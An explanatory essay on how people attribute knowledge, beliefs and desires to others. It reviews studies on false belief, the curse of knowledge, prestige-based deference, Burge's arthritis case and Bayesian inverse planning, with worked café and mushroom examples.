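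When swaps are rare, even observers with plenty of capacity mostly treat actors as knowing or not knowing, and work out what an actor believes only after a swap. People may do something similar. In experiments that Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite, people judged what someone knew at least as quickly as what the person believed. If people had to identify the belief first and then check it against the facts, judging knowledge should have taken longer.

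### Where factive attribution goes wrong

A factive observer's limits show most clearly when the actor's belief is accidentally true. When the item leaves its box, the observer deletes its record that the actor knows where the item is. When the item comes back, the observer can't restore that record, because it has no record of what the actor thought. The low-capacity observer does worse here than one that takes in no information about the actor, because the latter always leans towards the item's real location.

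Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques make the same mistake. They can predict what an individual will do when it knows where something is, but not reliably when its belief is true only by luck. Non-human primates also tend to fail false-belief tests in the way the model predicts. In one study, they seemed to find every outcome equally surprising, including a search in a box that had never held the item.

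Young children fail differently. A factive observer could barely predict where Sally will look, but three-year-olds expect her to look in the box. Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that their low-capacity observer leans only slightly towards the item's real location, which probably isn't enough to explain the children's answers. Leslie's account predicts these answers directly, because children who fail to inhibit their own belief attribute it to Sally. The monkeys may have stopped assuming that the agent knows where the item is, while the children may not have reached that step.

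Treating everyone who doesn't know as equally ignorant also discards useful information. Suppose an actor has looked in one of three boxes and found it empty. The actor will try one of the other two, but an observer who considers only that the actor doesn't know which box is right will expect a search in any of the three.

False beliefs can also be informative to someone who knows they are false. Quillien and Taylor-Davies imagine that Bob thinks red items are valuable and blue ones worthless, when the reverse is true. He has seen a red item and a blue item go into different boxes, and you haven't. If you see Bob heading for one box, you can infer that the valuable item is in the other. You can do this only if you know both what he believes and that he is wrong.

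### When the agent knows more

The observer may also need to correct for what the agent knows and the observer doesn't. Suppose that from across the street you see Mara reading a notice on a café's door. You may be able to tell that she knows whether the café is open, even if you don't. The default of attributing your own beliefs to her can't give you this attribution, because you have no belief about whether the café is open.

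Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge before belief*, treat this as one of the distinctive features of attributing knowledge. Two others are that people attribute knowledge only of what is true, and that knowing something takes more than having a true belief about it. They argue that these features make sense if the main function of attributing knowledge is to learn from others about the world. On this view, Mara's knowledge interests us because we can learn about the café from her.

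Quillien and Taylor-Davies think this may be only part of the explanation. They took the summaries their observers had developed to predict actors and used them to infer the item's location from the actor's choice. The factive observer did nearly as well as possible, because it relied on actors who knew where the item was and ignored those who didn't. So an ability that evolved for predicting others could also have been useful for learning from them, although Quillien and Taylor-Davies think it plausible that both uses mattered.

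If Sally watches Anne move the ball, we could say that Sally knows where it is or that she has a true belief about where it is. In a commentary on the paper by Phillips and colleagues, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2020) agrees that observers ordinarily attribute knowledge in simple cases like this, but thinks that defending the claim requires explaining how the two attributions differ in the observer's mind. The results with chimpanzees and macaques suggest that they do differ, since these animals can track what others know but not beliefs that merely happen to be true.

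### How well adults correct

Adults pass the Sally task easily, but they may still not correct enough for what an agent could not know. In hindsight experiments, people who know how an event turned out reliably overestimate how well someone without that knowledge could have predicted it. Neither warnings nor cash rewards for accuracy get rid of this bias, known as the curse of knowledge.

Susan Birch and Paul Bloom proposed that the same bias makes false beliefs hard for children to understand. In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), they found the bias in children aged three to five, and it was stronger in the younger ones. The children misjudged what another person knew only when they knew more than that person. If they had been projecting their own state of mind, they should also have underestimated what others knew when they knew less themselves.

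Birch and Bloom then looked for the bias in adults, in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007). Their participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that the red one now stands where the blue one was. The participants estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. Those who knew only that the violin had moved gave average estimates of 23% for the red container and 71% for the blue one. Those who knew that the violin was in the red container gave average estimates of 34% and 59%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container, which was not where the blue one had been, had no clear effect.

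Birch and Bloom concluded that what adults know distorts their predictions when they have a plausible reason to expect the agent to act in line with it. Here, the reason is that Vicki might go back to where she left her violin.

The effect is probably much smaller than this experiment suggested. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with 3,074 people in total. They measured the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Knowing that the violin was in the red container, compared with knowing only that it had moved, had an effect of 0.47 in the original experiment and 0.20 in the new ones. Compared with knowing that it was in the purple container, the effect fell from 0.65 to 0.24. The standard deviation was a little over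 20 percentage points, so an effect of 0.20 shifts the average estimate by four or five points.

With about 50 people in each group, Birch and Bloom had only about a 17% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Experiments this small tend to detect such an effect only when chance has exaggerated it. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt also doubt that the remaining effect is purely egocentric. In two of their experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container gave the red one a higher probability than people who didn't know where it was. In another, they gave the red one a lower probability. Across all seven experiments, knowing that the violin was in the red container didn't reliably lower the estimate for the blue one, where Vicki had left it.

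Other researchers have reported the bias with similar tasks, but Samuel (2022), in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?*, found that ignorance can distort predictions too. In his task, a man puts a ball in a box and his children move it while he is away. People who learned only that the ball had moved gave more probability to boxes the story never mentioned than people who learned where it had gone. The first group didn't know where the ball was, so that knowledge can't have caused their errors. Samuel suggests that egocentric errors may be more likely when uncertainty makes people deliberate.

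### The sandbox and the director

The sandbox task uses a continuous space, so it can detect a slight bias as well as an outright mistake. In Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff's (2013) version, someone hides an object in a sandbox, and a companion moves it while that person is away. The participant then points to where the first person will look for it. If the participant's own knowledge has an effect, the answer should shift from the original spot towards the new one.

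Samuel, Legg and colleagues had found egocentric bias in an experiment before the one in *The unreliability of egocentric bias across self-other and memory-belief distinctions* (2018). The average bias was 5.1% when people predicted where someone with a false belief would look, and 1.4% when they recalled the original spot themselves. But the bias was as large as in the false-belief task when people were asked where a film of the hiding would show the object. A film has no beliefs, so the difficulty may lie in answering from any out-of-date record. In the 2018 experiment, with 153 adults, they found no evidence that people were more biased about another person's belief than about their own memory.

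A small average shift can also come from averaging two very different kinds of answer. O’Connor and colleagues found that answers in a later sandbox study by Bernstein clustered around both the old spot and the new one. When they removed adults who had missed the correct spot by 14 inches or more, the remaining bias was less than half an inch and no longer statistically significant. So the average shift may have come mainly from a few people who got the question wrong, rather than from a slight bias in everyone.

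Other people's beliefs might also influence the observer's own actions. We might expect this if observers understand a belief by briefly adopting it, as simulation theorists propose. In *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025) asked adults to find a ball for themselves. In two studies, their searches shifted towards the place where another person wrongly thought the ball was. A third study, with more participants, hid the ball's new location from them. This should have strengthened the influence, but the effect disappeared.

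These tasks tell people to think about someone else's belief, but in the director task, which Boaz Keysar and his colleagues developed, participants have to realise for themselves that the other person's perspective matters. The participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and some compartments have backs that block the director's view. Suppose the director asks for the small candle, and the smallest of three candles is in a compartment that only the participant can see into. The director must mean the next smallest, but adults often reach for the hidden one, even though they know the director can't see it. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that they may not realise this is relevant to the request.

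How often people make this mistake probably depends on how much effort they put in. *The division of labor in communication* (2018) develops the idea that people weigh the benefit of taking someone else's perspective against the mental effort it requires. If so, a listener can put less effort into this when the speaker is taking care to be clear. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt point to evidence that adults in interactive conversation quickly use what others believe.

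Adults seem to be good at working out what someone else believes when they think about it, and the bigger risk is that they don't think about it at all. They can also correct too much, by assuming that someone doesn't know a thing she does know. If a tourist walks straight past a flooded café to the one on the next street, someone may already have told her about the flood.

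## Using deference and expertise to judge who knows what

Observers often can't find out what an agent has seen or read, especially when the agent's knowledge took years to build up. But they can learn something from how other people treat the agent. Say Mara is picking mushrooms with her friend Tomas. She holds one up, he shakes his head, and she throws it away. Mara has deferred to Tomas, meaning she let his judgement settle whether to keep the mushroom.

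An observer who knows nothing about mushrooms can still infer from this that Mara probably wasn't sure about the mushroom, since she asked. She also seems to think that Tomas knows which ones are safe, and to believe now that this one isn't. The observer may also conclude that Tomas does know, but only by assuming that Mara is good at telling who knows about mushrooms. Her deference is good evidence of his expertise if she has spent years comparing his answers with a field guide, but it is no evidence if she would defer to anyone with a basket, because then she would have deferred to him whether or not he was an expert.

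### Believing, going along and giving in

Mara might also throw the mushroom away without believing Tomas. She may think it is perfectly good but not want to argue, or Tomas may own the wood and send home anyone who ignores him. She does the same thing in each case, so the observer has to watch what she does next. If Tomas persuaded her, she will leave that kind of mushroom alone when she comes back by herself, and warn her brother about it. If she was being polite, she will probably pick one the next time she is alone. If she was afraid of being sent home, she may pocket one as soon as he turns round.

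Even young children go along with claims they don't believe. In an experiment described in *The Quest for Truth* (2025), an experimenter made a surprising false claim that children could test for themselves. Of the children who had tested it, and so knew it was wrong, 43% still endorsed it with one kind of experimenter and 29% with another. Whether children test a claim can therefore reveal doubts that don't show in their answers. Similarly, if Mara nods at Tomas's verdict and then looks the mushroom up at home, she was probably less convinced than she appeared.

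*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) distinguishes prestige from dominance, which helps to separate respect from fear. People defer to a dominant person because that person can hurt them, but they defer freely to a prestigious person because they admire that person's skill or knowledge and want to stay close enough to learn from it. On this theory, evolution favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them, and learners offer deference in exchange for access. Deference to a prestigious person is therefore evidence that others think this person has something to teach, whereas deference to a dominant person shows only what others think will happen if they refuse.

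Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, found that dominance and prestige were separate routes to influence. Because both work, an observer can't tell them apart just by seeing who gets their way. A better test is whether people keep obeying the influential person after that person leaves the room. Toddlers already seem to understand this. In earlier experiments that Margoni, Nava and Surian (2026) describe in *Preschoolers, but not yet toddlers, prefer to allocate epistemic trust to leaders*, toddlers expected people to go on obeying a respected leader who had left, but not a bully.

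Margoni and colleagues then tested whether children also learn more readily from leaders. They showed 445 Italian children and 32 adults cartoons in which three characters bowed to a leader and gave it their ball, while a bully hit them with a stick and took the ball. The leader and the bully then pointed to different unfamiliar objects, and each called its own object a "zaffo". When the experimenter asked for the zaffo, 65% of three- and four-year-olds handed over the leader's object, as did 84% of nine- and ten-year-olds. These figures leave out participants who picked a third, familiar object. Only 33% of one- and two-year-olds chose the leader's object, but there were just 40 children in this age group, and they looked at the two objects for equally long.

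Bowing to a leader doesn't show that the leader knows what a zaffo is, and the children may simply have sided with the character they liked. Margoni and colleagues doubt that liking fully explains the result, because toddlers already prefer characters who win without force. If liking were enough, the preference for the leader's word should have appeared by that age too.

### Learning from bystanders

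Children also use bystanders' reactions to decide which of two people is right. Fusaro and Harris (2008), in *Children assess informant reliability using bystanders' non-verbal cues*, had four-year-olds watch two adults give different names to an unfamiliar object. Two bystanders nodded and smiled at one adult, and frowned and shook their heads at the other. The children mostly accepted the name that the bystanders approved of. The bystanders then left, and the two adults disagreed about new objects. Children with a more advanced understanding of mental states continued to trust the adult who had won approval, so they had apparently learned something about her as well as about the first object's name.

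Children may follow an adult whom bystanders merely watch, even if the bystanders don't nod. In an experiment reported in *Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek and colleagues, 2012), bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored another. The two adults then chose between foods, drinks, objects and names for things. The odds of three- and four-year-olds following the watched adult were more than twice the odds of their following the other. The children were also selective. When bystanders had watched an adult use an object, the odds of the children copying her use of objects were almost five times as high, but the children were no more likely to copy her choice of food.

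Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, review this experiment alongside a later one by Chudek's group that found no such effect. In the later experiment, children aged two to seven learned to open a puzzle box. They were as willing to copy pointless steps from a woman whom others had ignored as from one whom others had watched. Attention is a weaker sign than a nod, because people also stare at someone who is doing something badly.

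Whether observers should follow these signs depends on how well prestige matches skill, which researchers have found hard to measure. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters shot more accurately, drew stronger bows and knew more animal calls, though they didn't have better eyesight. But among the Tsimane in the Bolivian Amazon, the men whom villagers named as important for their personal qualities knew no more about medicinal plants than others did. Most nominations went to people with formal positions, so the nominations may have reflected power more than esteem. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is difficult to say whether prestige and skill go together.

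People may also defer to someone for reasons other than learning. A young man might help a respected hunter to get meat or an ally. Chellappoo (2021) argued that people pursuing their own goals could have produced the results of two studies that others had cited as evidence of a bias towards copying prestigious people.

People sometimes rely on prestige even when it is useless. In a computer game that Atkisson and colleagues designed, players made virtual arrowheads and could copy one another's designs. They could see how long others had looked at each design, and they tended to copy the ones viewed longest, although viewing time had no connection with success. In the last of three rounds they could also see each design's score, but they gave viewing time about as much weight as scores.

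When people follow whoever others are following, a small early lead can grow quickly. *From leadership to influencers* (ASU News, 2026) describes a study in which people considered how often others had copied each member of their group. Within minutes, one or two people were often shaping most of a group's decisions. An observer who arrives late will see many people deferring to one person and may not realise that most of them are doing so only because others are.

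But people can ignore status when they have better evidence. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports on groups that had to choose a member to take a bonus quiz. The groups tended to pick members who had done well in an earlier quiz, and neither prestige nor dominance predicted whom they chose.

### Recognising knowledge from what someone does

An observer may be able to tell who knows something even without bystanders, because knowledge lets people do things that would otherwise take luck. Aboody, Huey and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Preschoolers decide who is knowledgeable, who to inform, and who to trust*, tested whether children understand this. They showed 64 four- and five-year-olds three cups with a toy animal under each, and said that one of two puppets had peeked. When the experimenter asked about a cup, one puppet named the animal before lifting the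 cup, and the other named it only after lifting the cup.

Both puppets were right about two cups, so a child who simply trusted accurate speakers couldn't have chosen between them. But 69% of the children said the puppet who spoke first had peeked, and 75% said he knew what was under the third cup. This is good reasoning, because even a puppet who knew which three animals were under the cups, but not which was where, would have named the first two correctly only one time in six. The other puppet would have been right whether or not he had peeked, so his answers are no evidence either way.

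An observer also needs to recognize what someone doesn't know. In a second experiment, the experimenter switched the third animal while both puppets were away. Neither puppet could have known about the new animal, but 62.5% of children still said that the one who had predicted correctly knew what was there. Perhaps they chose him only because they had to choose someone; they took about two seconds longer to answer this question than the one about who had peeked.

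Aboody and colleagues therefore asked another 64 children which puppet they wanted to tell about the new animal. Of these, 42% chose the puppet who had predicted correctly and 58% chose the other, which isn't reliably different from chance. The researchers take this as a sign that children realised neither puppet knew. But given the margin of error, as many as 70% of children could prefer to tell the other puppet, which we would expect if many of them thought the first one already knew. A final experiment gives better evidence that children use their judgements about knowledge without prompting. The puppets disagreed about the last cup, and children tended to believe the one who had predicted correctly.

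### Deferring about the meaning of a word

People also defer to others about what their own words mean, and this affects which beliefs an observer should attribute to them. Tyler Burge gave the best-known example in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it is in his wrists and fingers and that stiff joints are a symptom. When his thigh begins to hurt, he tells his doctor he fears the arthritis has spread there. The doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else could be wrong.

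It seems natural to say that the man falsely believed he had arthritis in his thigh. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, sensations and history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider range of conditions, including the one in his thigh. There, he would say the same thing to his doctor and be right, but he wouldn't be expressing a belief about arthritis, because the word means something else in that community. Since nothing inside the man has changed, Burge concludes that what the man believes depends partly on how other people use the word. Someone who examined only the man, however closely, couldn't tell which belief he had.

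The main objection is that the man has his own concept, which applies to ailments in the thigh as well as in the joints. On this view, his belief about his thigh was true, and he was wrong only about what other people mean by "arthritis". That would make more of his beliefs true, as a simple principle of charity recommends.

Burge replies that people don't normally interpret one another this way, and that the man doesn't interpret himself this way. When the doctor corrects him, he accepts that he was wrong about his thigh, rather than claiming that he was right in his own sense of the word. He may have been wrong about the word too, but he can make both mistakes at once. Burge agrees that a large enough misunderstanding calls for reinterpretation. If someone who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink says he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, we shouldn't conclude that he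 believes he has been drinking apes.

The man's reaction to the doctor is useful evidence, because someone who meant something else would be more likely to rephrase the claim than to drop it. It doesn't fully answer the objection, since the man could have had his own concept all along and adopted the doctor's during the conversation. But Burge's attribution explains why he asked a doctor whether he had arthritis and let the doctor decide. So when an agent uses a technical word oddly, the observer should find out whose correction the agent would accept before deciding what the agent believes.

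### Mistaking a role or a manner for knowledge

An observer can also mistake the advantages of someone's position for knowledge, as Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz showed in *Social roles, social control, and biases in social-perception processes* (1977). They paired Stanford students and randomly chose one of each pair to be the questioner. The questioner wrote ten difficult questions from his or her own knowledge, and the other student answered about four correctly. Both students then rated their own and each other's general knowledge on a 100-point scale, with 50 as the Stanford average. In a second experiment, onlookers watched a re-enactment of the quiz and also gave ratings.

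| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Contestants | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| Onlookers | 82.1 | 48.9 |

Everyone knew who had written the questions and that chance had decided the roles. The questioners would have known the answers even if they knew little else, so knowing them was no evidence of unusual general knowledge. The onlookers' main mistake was to overrate the questioner, since they rated the contestant about average. Imagining the students swapping places would have helped them. Teachers, interviewers and managers have a similar advantage whenever they choose the topic.

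A person's high standing may also change what the observer believes. Tooming (2021), in *Politics of Folk Psychology*, hypothesizes that when people attribute a belief to someone of higher standing, they tend to adopt it themselves, though he says this needs testing. If he is right, observers could reason in a circle by adopting an important person's belief and then counting their agreement as a sign that the person is well informed.

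Observers also judge knowledge by how confident someone seems. This often works because people who know little about a subject struggle to discuss it confidently. But Jiménez and Mesoudi point out that confidence is easier to fake than other people's freely given deference.

It also matters whether someone is more confident when they are more likely to be right. Suppose that Tomas and his neighbour Ida each identify 80% of mushrooms correctly. Tomas says he is certain every time. Ida says she is certain for half the mushrooms, and she identifies 98% of those correctly and 62% of the rest. When she is certain, her word is much more reliable than his, although they are equally accurate overall. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, found that adults trusted people less when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Five- and six-year-olds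 used both confidence and accuracy, but not the relation between them.

Even so, Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Do children interpret informants’ confidence as person-specific or situational?*, found that four- and five-year-olds mostly took a person's confidence as a sign of how sure that person was about the matter at hand, rather than as a permanent trait. This seems sensible, because someone can be sure about mushrooms and hesitant about birds.

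People can also sound knowledgeable just by being specific. In experiments described in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), children relied more on informative claims they couldn't check than on tautologies, which were certain to be true. They also preferred to learn new words from people who had made informative claims. It is reasonable to avoid someone who has nothing to teach, but people can easily make up specific claims.

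### How much agreement is worth

If one person's opinion of Tomas could be mistaken, it seems safer to rely on several. Preschoolers do this too. In an experiment by Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) with 16 three-year-olds and 16 four-year-olds, three informants picked out one object and a fourth picked out another, and the children tended to side with the three. But Aboody and colleagues cite two studies in which children sided with a lone dissenter who was better informed than the majority.

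How much agreement is worth depends on how the people who agree reached their opinions. Suppose that an observer thinks it fifty-fifty whether Tomas is a mushroom expert, and that five villagers then say he is. Each has tested him separately, and each test gives the right verdict 70% of the time, whether or not he is an expert. If he is, the chance that all five say so is $0.7^5$, or about 16.8%. If he isn't, it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. The posterior probability that he is an expert is therefore

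$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7^5}{0.5\times 0.7^5+0.5\times 0.3^5}\approx 0.986$$

Now suppose that only Ida has tested him, and the other four repeat whatever she says. Once she has said that he is an expert, the others are certain to say so too, whether she is right or wrong, so they add no evidence:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.3}=0.7$$

The observer hears the same five statements in both cases, but should be almost 99% sure that Tomas is an expert in the first and only 70% sure in the second. All five villagers may sincerely believe he is an expert in either case, so the observer can attribute this belief to them without knowing how they came by it. But in the second case, their agreement loses most of its value as evidence about Tomas.

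Usually the observer won't know whether the villagers tested him separately or copied one another. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that Tomas is an expert is about 74%, much closer to the lower figure. Five people judging separately, each with a 30% chance of being wrong, will often disagree, so hearing the same answer from all of them raises the probability that they copied one another from 50% to about 85%.

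People don't always discount agreement that comes from a shared source. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave people several articles that agreed with one another. For some readers, the articles drew on separate primary sources, while for others they all relied on the same one. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when they had just said that agreement between separate sources was more believable.

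The readers may not have been sure that the separate sources were independent, since several experts can rely on the same data. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this explanation in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2022). When they made it clear that the sources were independent, people did give more weight to separate sources than to a single repeated one.

Repetition can sometimes be evidence too. The calculation assumed that the other four villagers would have repeated anything Ida said. But if they listen to her because she has been right about people before, and would have kept quiet otherwise, their deference is some evidence that her verdict on Tomas is good. So the observer should ask each of them how they know about Tomas, and what would have made them disagree with Ida.

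## Working back from an action to a belief and a desire

From Mara's deference to Tomas, an observer can learn something about what she believes, but very little about what she wants. To learn what she wants, the observer usually has to watch what she does. Suppose her street has a north café and a south café, and this morning she goes to the south one. She may prefer it, or she may prefer the north café but think it is shut. Reverse practical inference is a way to work out how likely each explanation is.

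### Reasons for an action

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional when we can ask "Why?" about it and expect the agent's reason as the answer. Her best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. He does it to work a pump, he works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and he fills the tank to poison the people inside, knowing that the water is contaminated. These all describe one action. If he doesn't know about the poison, he isn't poisoning anyone intentionally, though the people will still die. So an observer can't infer his aim from the result without knowing what he believes about the water.

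In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), Georg Henrik von Wright set out a schema for practical inference in which someone intends to bring something about, thinks they can't do it without taking a certain step, and so sets about taking it. An observer who starts from the step has to look for an intention and a belief that would together lead to it, and can usually find several such pairs.

Donald Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. By a reason he meant a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Mara might want coffee and know that the south café sells it, but go there only because she owes the owner money. So finding a belief and a desire that fit an action isn't enough to show that the agent acted on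 them. Davidson concluded that the reason someone acts on is the one that causes the action. Von Wright disagreed, because he thought that explaining an action by its reasons was different from giving its cause.

In practice, people rarely check whether a reason caused the action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) discusses the explanation that a chicken crossed the road because it wanted to be on the other side. The want comes before the crossing, as a cause would, but we accept the explanation because crossing makes sense for a chicken with that want. We don't ask whether the want was needed to produce the crossing. This is a reasonable way to find candidate reasons, but every reason that fits will pass, so the observer still has to compare them.

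### The procedure

An observer who has seen Mara go south can compare the candidates in four steps:

1. List the pairs of a belief and a desire that might lie behind the action.
2. For each pair, work out what a reasonable agent with that belief and that desire would do.
3. Compare this with what Mara did, and estimate how likely she was to do it if she had that pair.
4. Weight each estimate by how likely the pair was before she did anything.

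If $a$ is the action, $b$ a belief and $d$ a desire, this is Bayes' rule again, with pairs as the hypotheses:

$$P(b,d\mid a)\propto P(a\mid b,d)\,P(b,d)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". To turn the results into probabilities, the observer divides each by their total.

The first factor, $P(a\mid b,d)$, comes from running practical inference forwards, from a belief and a desire to an action. The second, $P(b,d)$, covers everything the observer had reason to think about Mara beforehand, including what the observer believes about the café, what Mara could have seen, and whom she listens to. The belief and the desire may be connected. For example, a regular at the north café is more likely to have heard that it is closing for the week.

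The first step matters because a pair that isn't on the list in effect has a prior of zero, and no action can raise it. But people's lists tend to be sensible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports an experiment in which people wrote explanations of why someone had ended up at a particular place to eat. The paper sorts these into four categories, and few fell into "Other". False beliefs and preferences were more common than time inconsistency, which means wanting one thing in advance and another when the moment comes. A Bayesian model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

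### The two cafés

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that Mara prefers the north café and a 40% chance that she prefers the south one. Whichever she prefers, the observer thinks there is an 80% chance that she believes the north café is open, and assumes she believes the south café is open. If she believes her preferred café is open, she goes there 90% of the time, and if she believes the north café is closed, she goes south 90% of the time. The remaining 10% covers errands, whims and reasons the observer hasn't thought of.

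She goes south. There are four pairs to consider:

| Mara prefers | She thinks the north café is | Prior | Chance of going south | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Open | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| North | Closed | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.21 |
| South | Open | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.56 |
| South | Closed | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.516. The two pairs in which she prefers the south café contribute 0.360 of this, so the probability that she prefers it rises from 0.40 to $0.360/0.516$, or about 0.70. The probability that she thinks the north café is closed also rises, from 0.20 to about 0.35. Both rise because either the preference or the belief would explain her walk.

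Evidence for either explanation now counts against the other. Before the walk, learning which café Mara preferred would not have changed the observer's estimate of whether she thought the north one was open. After the walk, it changes that estimate a lot. If a friend says that Mara prefers the north café, only the first two rows are left, and the probability that she thinks it is closed rises from 0.35 to $0.108/0.156$, or about 0.69. If the friend says that she prefers the south café, the probability falls back to 0.20, since her preference already explains the walk. An observer who updated the probabilities of the belief and the desire separately would miss this dependence.

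Now take an observer who knows that the north café is open and assumes that Mara knows it too. This observer considers only whether she prefers north or south:

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.9}{0.4\times 0.9+0.6\times 0.1}\approx 0.86$$

So the observer is 86% sure that Mara prefers the south café, when 70% would be right. If Mara thinks the north café is closed, her walk is no evidence of which café she prefers, because she would go south 90% of the time whichever she preferred. An observer who knew she thought this would leave the probability that she prefers the south café at 40%, while one who assumes she knows the facts would raise it to 86%.

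If Mara had gone north, the assumption would have caused a much smaller error. Only one of the four pairs makes going north likely, so the full calculation gives a 92% chance that she prefers the north café and a 96% chance that she thinks it is open. The observer who takes her knowledge for granted gets 93% for the preference.

### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow this kind of calculation when the action is a whole path. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. From his door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round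 the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food most, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he had thought the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot. These judgments follow from his path. They couldn't have come from looking only at what he was walking towards, because the Mexican truck isn't in the scene. If he had liked Korean food most, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had liked Lebanese food more than Korean, he wouldn't have turned back. The longer walk was worth the effort only if he thought he might find something better.

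Baker and colleagues built a model that makes these inferences. It extends the café calculation by including what the agent sees on the way. Let $S$ be the situation, $V$ what the agent sees, $B_0$ and $B_1$ the agent's beliefs before and after seeing it, $D$ the agent's desires and $A$ the action. For a single action, the observer's conclusion is

$$P(B_0,B_1,D,V,S\mid A)\propto P(A\mid B_1,D)\,P(B_1\mid V,B_0)\,P(V\mid S)\,P(B_0,D,S)$$

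The rightmost factor is the observer's prior over the student's beliefs, his desires and where the trucks are. The next factor to the left covers what the student can see from where he stands. The remaining factors cover how he rationally updates his beliefs from what he sees, and then how he chooses an action that suits his new beliefs and his desires, with a small penalty for every step he walks.

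The model also allows for mistakes. The agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected utility, or how good the agent expects it to be, counting the walk. The agent picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always takes the better option when $\beta$ is large. Mara's 90% would correspond to a difference in $\beta U$ of about 2.2 between the two cafés, since 90% means odds of nine to one and $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.

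In the first experiment, 16 adults watched short animations of 73 such scenarios, with different walls, trucks and paths. After each one, they rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had believed at the start about the far spot. In the second experiment, 176 people saw the agent's path but not the three food carts, and had to work out from its search where the carts stood. Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

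| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from the agent's motion, with no beliefs or desires | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The second row describes the observer who got 0.86 in the café case. Because this model can't represent a mistaken belief, it fails to predict ratings of belief, but it also does clearly worse on desires. The third row shows that effort matters too. If walking took no effort, an observer could infer little from a trip round the building about what the student hoped to find there.

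The full model fits people's judgements of desire better than their judgements of belief. On beliefs, it barely beats the motion model, which uses only the agent's movement and in effect treats movement towards a spot as a sign that the agent thinks there is something good there. So the belief ratings alone don't show that people work back through a plan. The evidence for that comes from the other two columns. The motion model is the worst of the four at predicting desires, and it needed a new set of 48 fitted weights for the second experiment, where it still did badly.

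Even the 0.91 for desires needs careful interpretation. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. The model is good at telling these types apart, but once the type is known, its finer predictions for individual scenarios add almost nothing to the fit for desires and only a little for beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent, so the fit covers only behaviour that has a sensible explanation.

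The second experiment seems more impressive than the first because its inferences take several steps. The agent likes Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian. The Afghan and Burmese carts may be closed, but the Colombian one is always open. Suppose the agent looks at the north spot, walks on until it can see the west spot, and then goes back north to eat without checking the east. It passed up the north cart at first, so it was hoping for something better. If the west cart had been Colombian, the Afghan cart would have been in the east, and the agent would have gone to look. So the Afghan cart must be in the west and closed, with the Burmese cart in the north and the Colombian cart in the east. People overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer.

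However, a match with people's judgements doesn't mean that the judgements are true. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real opinion about Mexican food, so there was nothing for the judgements to be right about. Baker and colleagues suggest that people plan efficiently when they walk towards food, so observers may well be accurate there. But observers may expect the same efficiency in situations where people plan badly.

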